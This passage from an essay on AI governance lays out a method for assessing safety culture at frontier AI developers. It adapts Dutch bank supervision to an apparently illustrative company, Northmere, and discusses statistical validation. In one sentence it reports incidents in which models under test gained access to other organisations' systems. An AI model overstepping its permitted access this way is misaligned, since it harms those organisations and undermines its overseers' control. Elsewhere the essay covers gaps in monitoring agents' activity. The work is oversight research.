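The company could truthfully announce that 90% of its employees find the debate open. The safety team largely agrees, but most of its members do not think objecting achieves anything. A survey that asked only whether people feel free to speak would not have shown this.

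People who did not reply could hold different views. Of the 90 safety staff who replied, 27 said that objections get a real answer. If the 30 who did not reply all thought so too, the total would be 57 of 120, which is still slightly less than half.

### Two meetings and a founder in control

Like DNB's inspections, the assessment takes about two months, more than half of the 110 days that Gomez and colleagues cite as the usual time between major releases. But because the cycle is short, Northmere's next release meeting falls in the seventh week, which lets the assessors check whether the pattern repeats.

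At this meeting, the chair asks everyone for objections. A tester questions one result, and the committee postpones the launch for three days to repeat the test. This did not happen last time. But the messages show that the launch had already slipped by a week because Northmere was short of computing capacity, so repeating the test caused no further delay. The committee also knew it was being observed. The assessors conclude that the committee can handle an objection well, but not that it would do so if the objection held up a launch that was otherwise ready.

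The board meets the following week for two hours and spends nine minutes on the risks of releases. Its papers record the disputed test as passed. None of the three directors the assessors interviewed had heard of the original score of 13 out of 50.

The directors could have done little about it anyway. Northmere has both problems Maijoor describes: a chief executive with a dominant shareholding and a board whose members have unequal rights. The head of safety can ask for a delay, but the founder can overrule the request, and the members of the release committee report to her. The trust's three directors can't outvote the other four.

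A bank supervisor can press the other directors to restrain a dominant chief executive. If Northmere's assessors tell the board that the founder is too dominant, they will mostly be telling people she can remove. They therefore arrange to present their findings to the trust as well. Charnock and colleagues recommend taking serious or unresolved concerns to a body of this kind, and name Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as examples. They add that such a body is useful only if it is independent and can compel the company to act. Northmere's trust is independent but has little power beyond its three votes, so it could do little more than object in public.

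### The judgement

The assessors follow DNB in accepting only findings that several kinds of evidence support.

| Possible finding | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| People speak freely, but leaders often leave objections to a release unanswered | Messages, interviews and survey | Accept |
| Leaders had in effect decided before the committee met | Messages, launch date and interviews | Accept for the release they studied |
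| The board lacked the information to challenge the release | Board papers, interviews and observed meeting | Accept |
| The founder punishes people who object | None | Do not accept |
| The model was too dangerous to release | A disputed test that nobody reran | No finding |

When the assessors show the founder her message from day 3, she says she meant it as an opinion. That is plausible, but all four colleagues who received it took it as a decision. She accepts that this is a problem, so the assessors choose orange rather than red on DNB's scale.

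DNB gives an institution rated orange until the medium term to change. Northmere may release three more models within a year, so its deadlines have to be tied to releases. Before the next release, the assessors want a named executive to answer every objection in writing, the board to see both the original and the corrected test scores, and any committee member to have the right to demand a rerun that takes less than a week. They also ask the founder to give her opinion last. If customers are again given a launch date before the committee has met, the rating becomes red.

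The assessors can't enforce their recommendations. They publish a report, and Northmere may remove trade secrets from it but not unfavourable findings. The assessors state whether the missing passages affect their conclusions. Northmere replies publicly, stating which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. This process may be enough to get a technical fault fixed. When METR found that Anthropic was not monitoring some of its agents' activity, the company fixed the bug in less than 24 hours. A founder's habit of speaking first will take longer to change, and bank supervisors, who have far greater powers, have often failed to get banks to act on their findings.

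### Why it is harder to validate than at banks

Banks fail often enough for researchers to compare those that failed with those that survived. This comparison is harder to make for AI developers, because there are few of them and it may be years before any suffers a catastrophe.

Suppose six developers operate for five years without a catastrophe, which amounts to 30 developer-years. If all six have the same risk and the years are independent, an annual risk of 10% each would still produce this record about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ = 0.042). We could therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that each developer's annual risk is below about 10%. That limit is not reassuring, because six developers with a 10% risk would have a 47% chance of at least one catastrophe every year. To lower the limit to 1%, the six would need about 50 years without a catastrophe.

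The assumptions are also generous. Developers use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so their risks are probably related. Their models are becoming more capable, so a safe year is weaker evidence that the next will be safe.

A catastrophe would also be only weak evidence of whether the ratings were accurate. If assessors had rated three of the six developers red and one of the six then had a catastrophe, there would be a 50% chance that it was a red one even if the ratings were uninformative. Bank supervisors have more cases to draw on. Maijoor points out that European supervisors oversee more than a hundred banks and so have seen far more than any one bank's executives.

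Assessors therefore need to track outcomes that happen more often. In the months before September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had incidents in which models under test gained access to other organisations' systems, and Anthropic disclosed three of them. Incidents like these are common enough to count, as are the smaller failures below.

| Outcome | What to count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
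| Missed commitments | Share of dated promises that the developer kept on time | Vague promises are easier to keep |
| Late incident reports | Time between an employee noticing an incident and the authorities hearing of it | A developer that notices few incidents has few late reports |
| Overruled objections | Share of overruled objections that later proved correct | Frightened employees raise few objections |
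| Lapsed fixes | Share of agreed changes still in use six months later | A developer may agree only to easy changes |

Assessors could record a sealed forecast before each release, and researchers who had not seen it could count the problems that followed. Six developers with three major releases a year would produce 90 release decisions in five years. Suppose two of the developers are rated red, and problems follow 12 of their 30 releases (40%) and 12 of the other developers' 60 (20%). A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the releases were independent. But the 30 releases come from two companies, and something else about one of them could explain the difference. If researchers instead compared one score per developer, the correlation between ratings and outcomes would have to be above about 0.81 to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. With the 19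 banks in DNB's 2023 review, the threshold would be 0.46.

Even a clear result would show only that the ratings predict late reports and ignored objections. Any link to catastrophes would have to be inferred. The inference is reasonable, because a company that ignores warnings is more likely to ignore one about a catastrophe, but a company that answers every objection can still miss a danger that nobody has thought of.

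### The arguments for and against trying

One reason to attempt a culture assessment is that testing models has limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a company's safeguards and working habits often matter as much to the risk as the model does. Its examples are whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how the company reacts to worrying behaviour. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators who attend meetings could learn whether decisions about releases and incidents follow the written process. Von Arx says employees help outsiders by telling them what they are missing.

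A developer could do part of the assessment itself. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends an audit function that is isolated from peer pressure and can challenge decisions. Such a function would help at Northmere, but an internal auditor there would report to a board that the founder controls, and the auditor might well share the belief about competitors.

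A trial could also be useful before anyone has shown that the ratings predict disasters. Northmere's assessors found that nobody had run a four-day test and that the board had never seen the original score. Both problems are worth correcting whether or not the orange rating predicts anything.

No one seems to have published a full argument against assessing culture at AI developers, but several objections to related work apply. Conley and colleagues doubt that DNB's programme would work as well outside the Netherlands, which is a serious concern because many of the leading developers are American. Maijoor's legal reason for not assessing personal styles applies even more strongly to a voluntary assessor, who has no legal objectives. The best substitute for such objectives is to tie each finding to the developer's own framework, as Northmere's assessors can do with the 20% limit.

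The time required is a weaker objection. If each interview takes 90 minutes and the survey takes ten, Northmere's employees spend about 180 hours on them, which is very little for a company of 1,200 people, though it excludes the time of lawyers and security staff. Evaluators' time is scarcer. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to draw people away from testing models before release, and Northmere's two engineers would be unavailable for eight weeks. A developer with few outside testers might be better off keeping them on the tests.

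Rehearsed answers are a bigger problem. Charnock and colleagues note that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to select documents and influence how its staff behave. Asking about a single decision made on a known date makes such preparation harder, especially when the assessors already have the messages about it. By a third or fourth assessment, though, leaders will know what to avoid writing down.

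The most serious objection to a culture assessment is that it could give false assurance. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. They could even do harm if a company used a favourable report to resist regulation or reassure worried staff. Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, and a culture assessor should insist on the same right.

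If the assessors had not read the messages, and the company had chosen the interviewees mainly from its leaders, they would probably have wrongly given Northmere a green rating. They would have seen an orderly release file, heard that the committee made the decision, and watched the committee postpone a launch to repeat a test. An assessor who can't read the messages or choose whom to interview should turn the work down.
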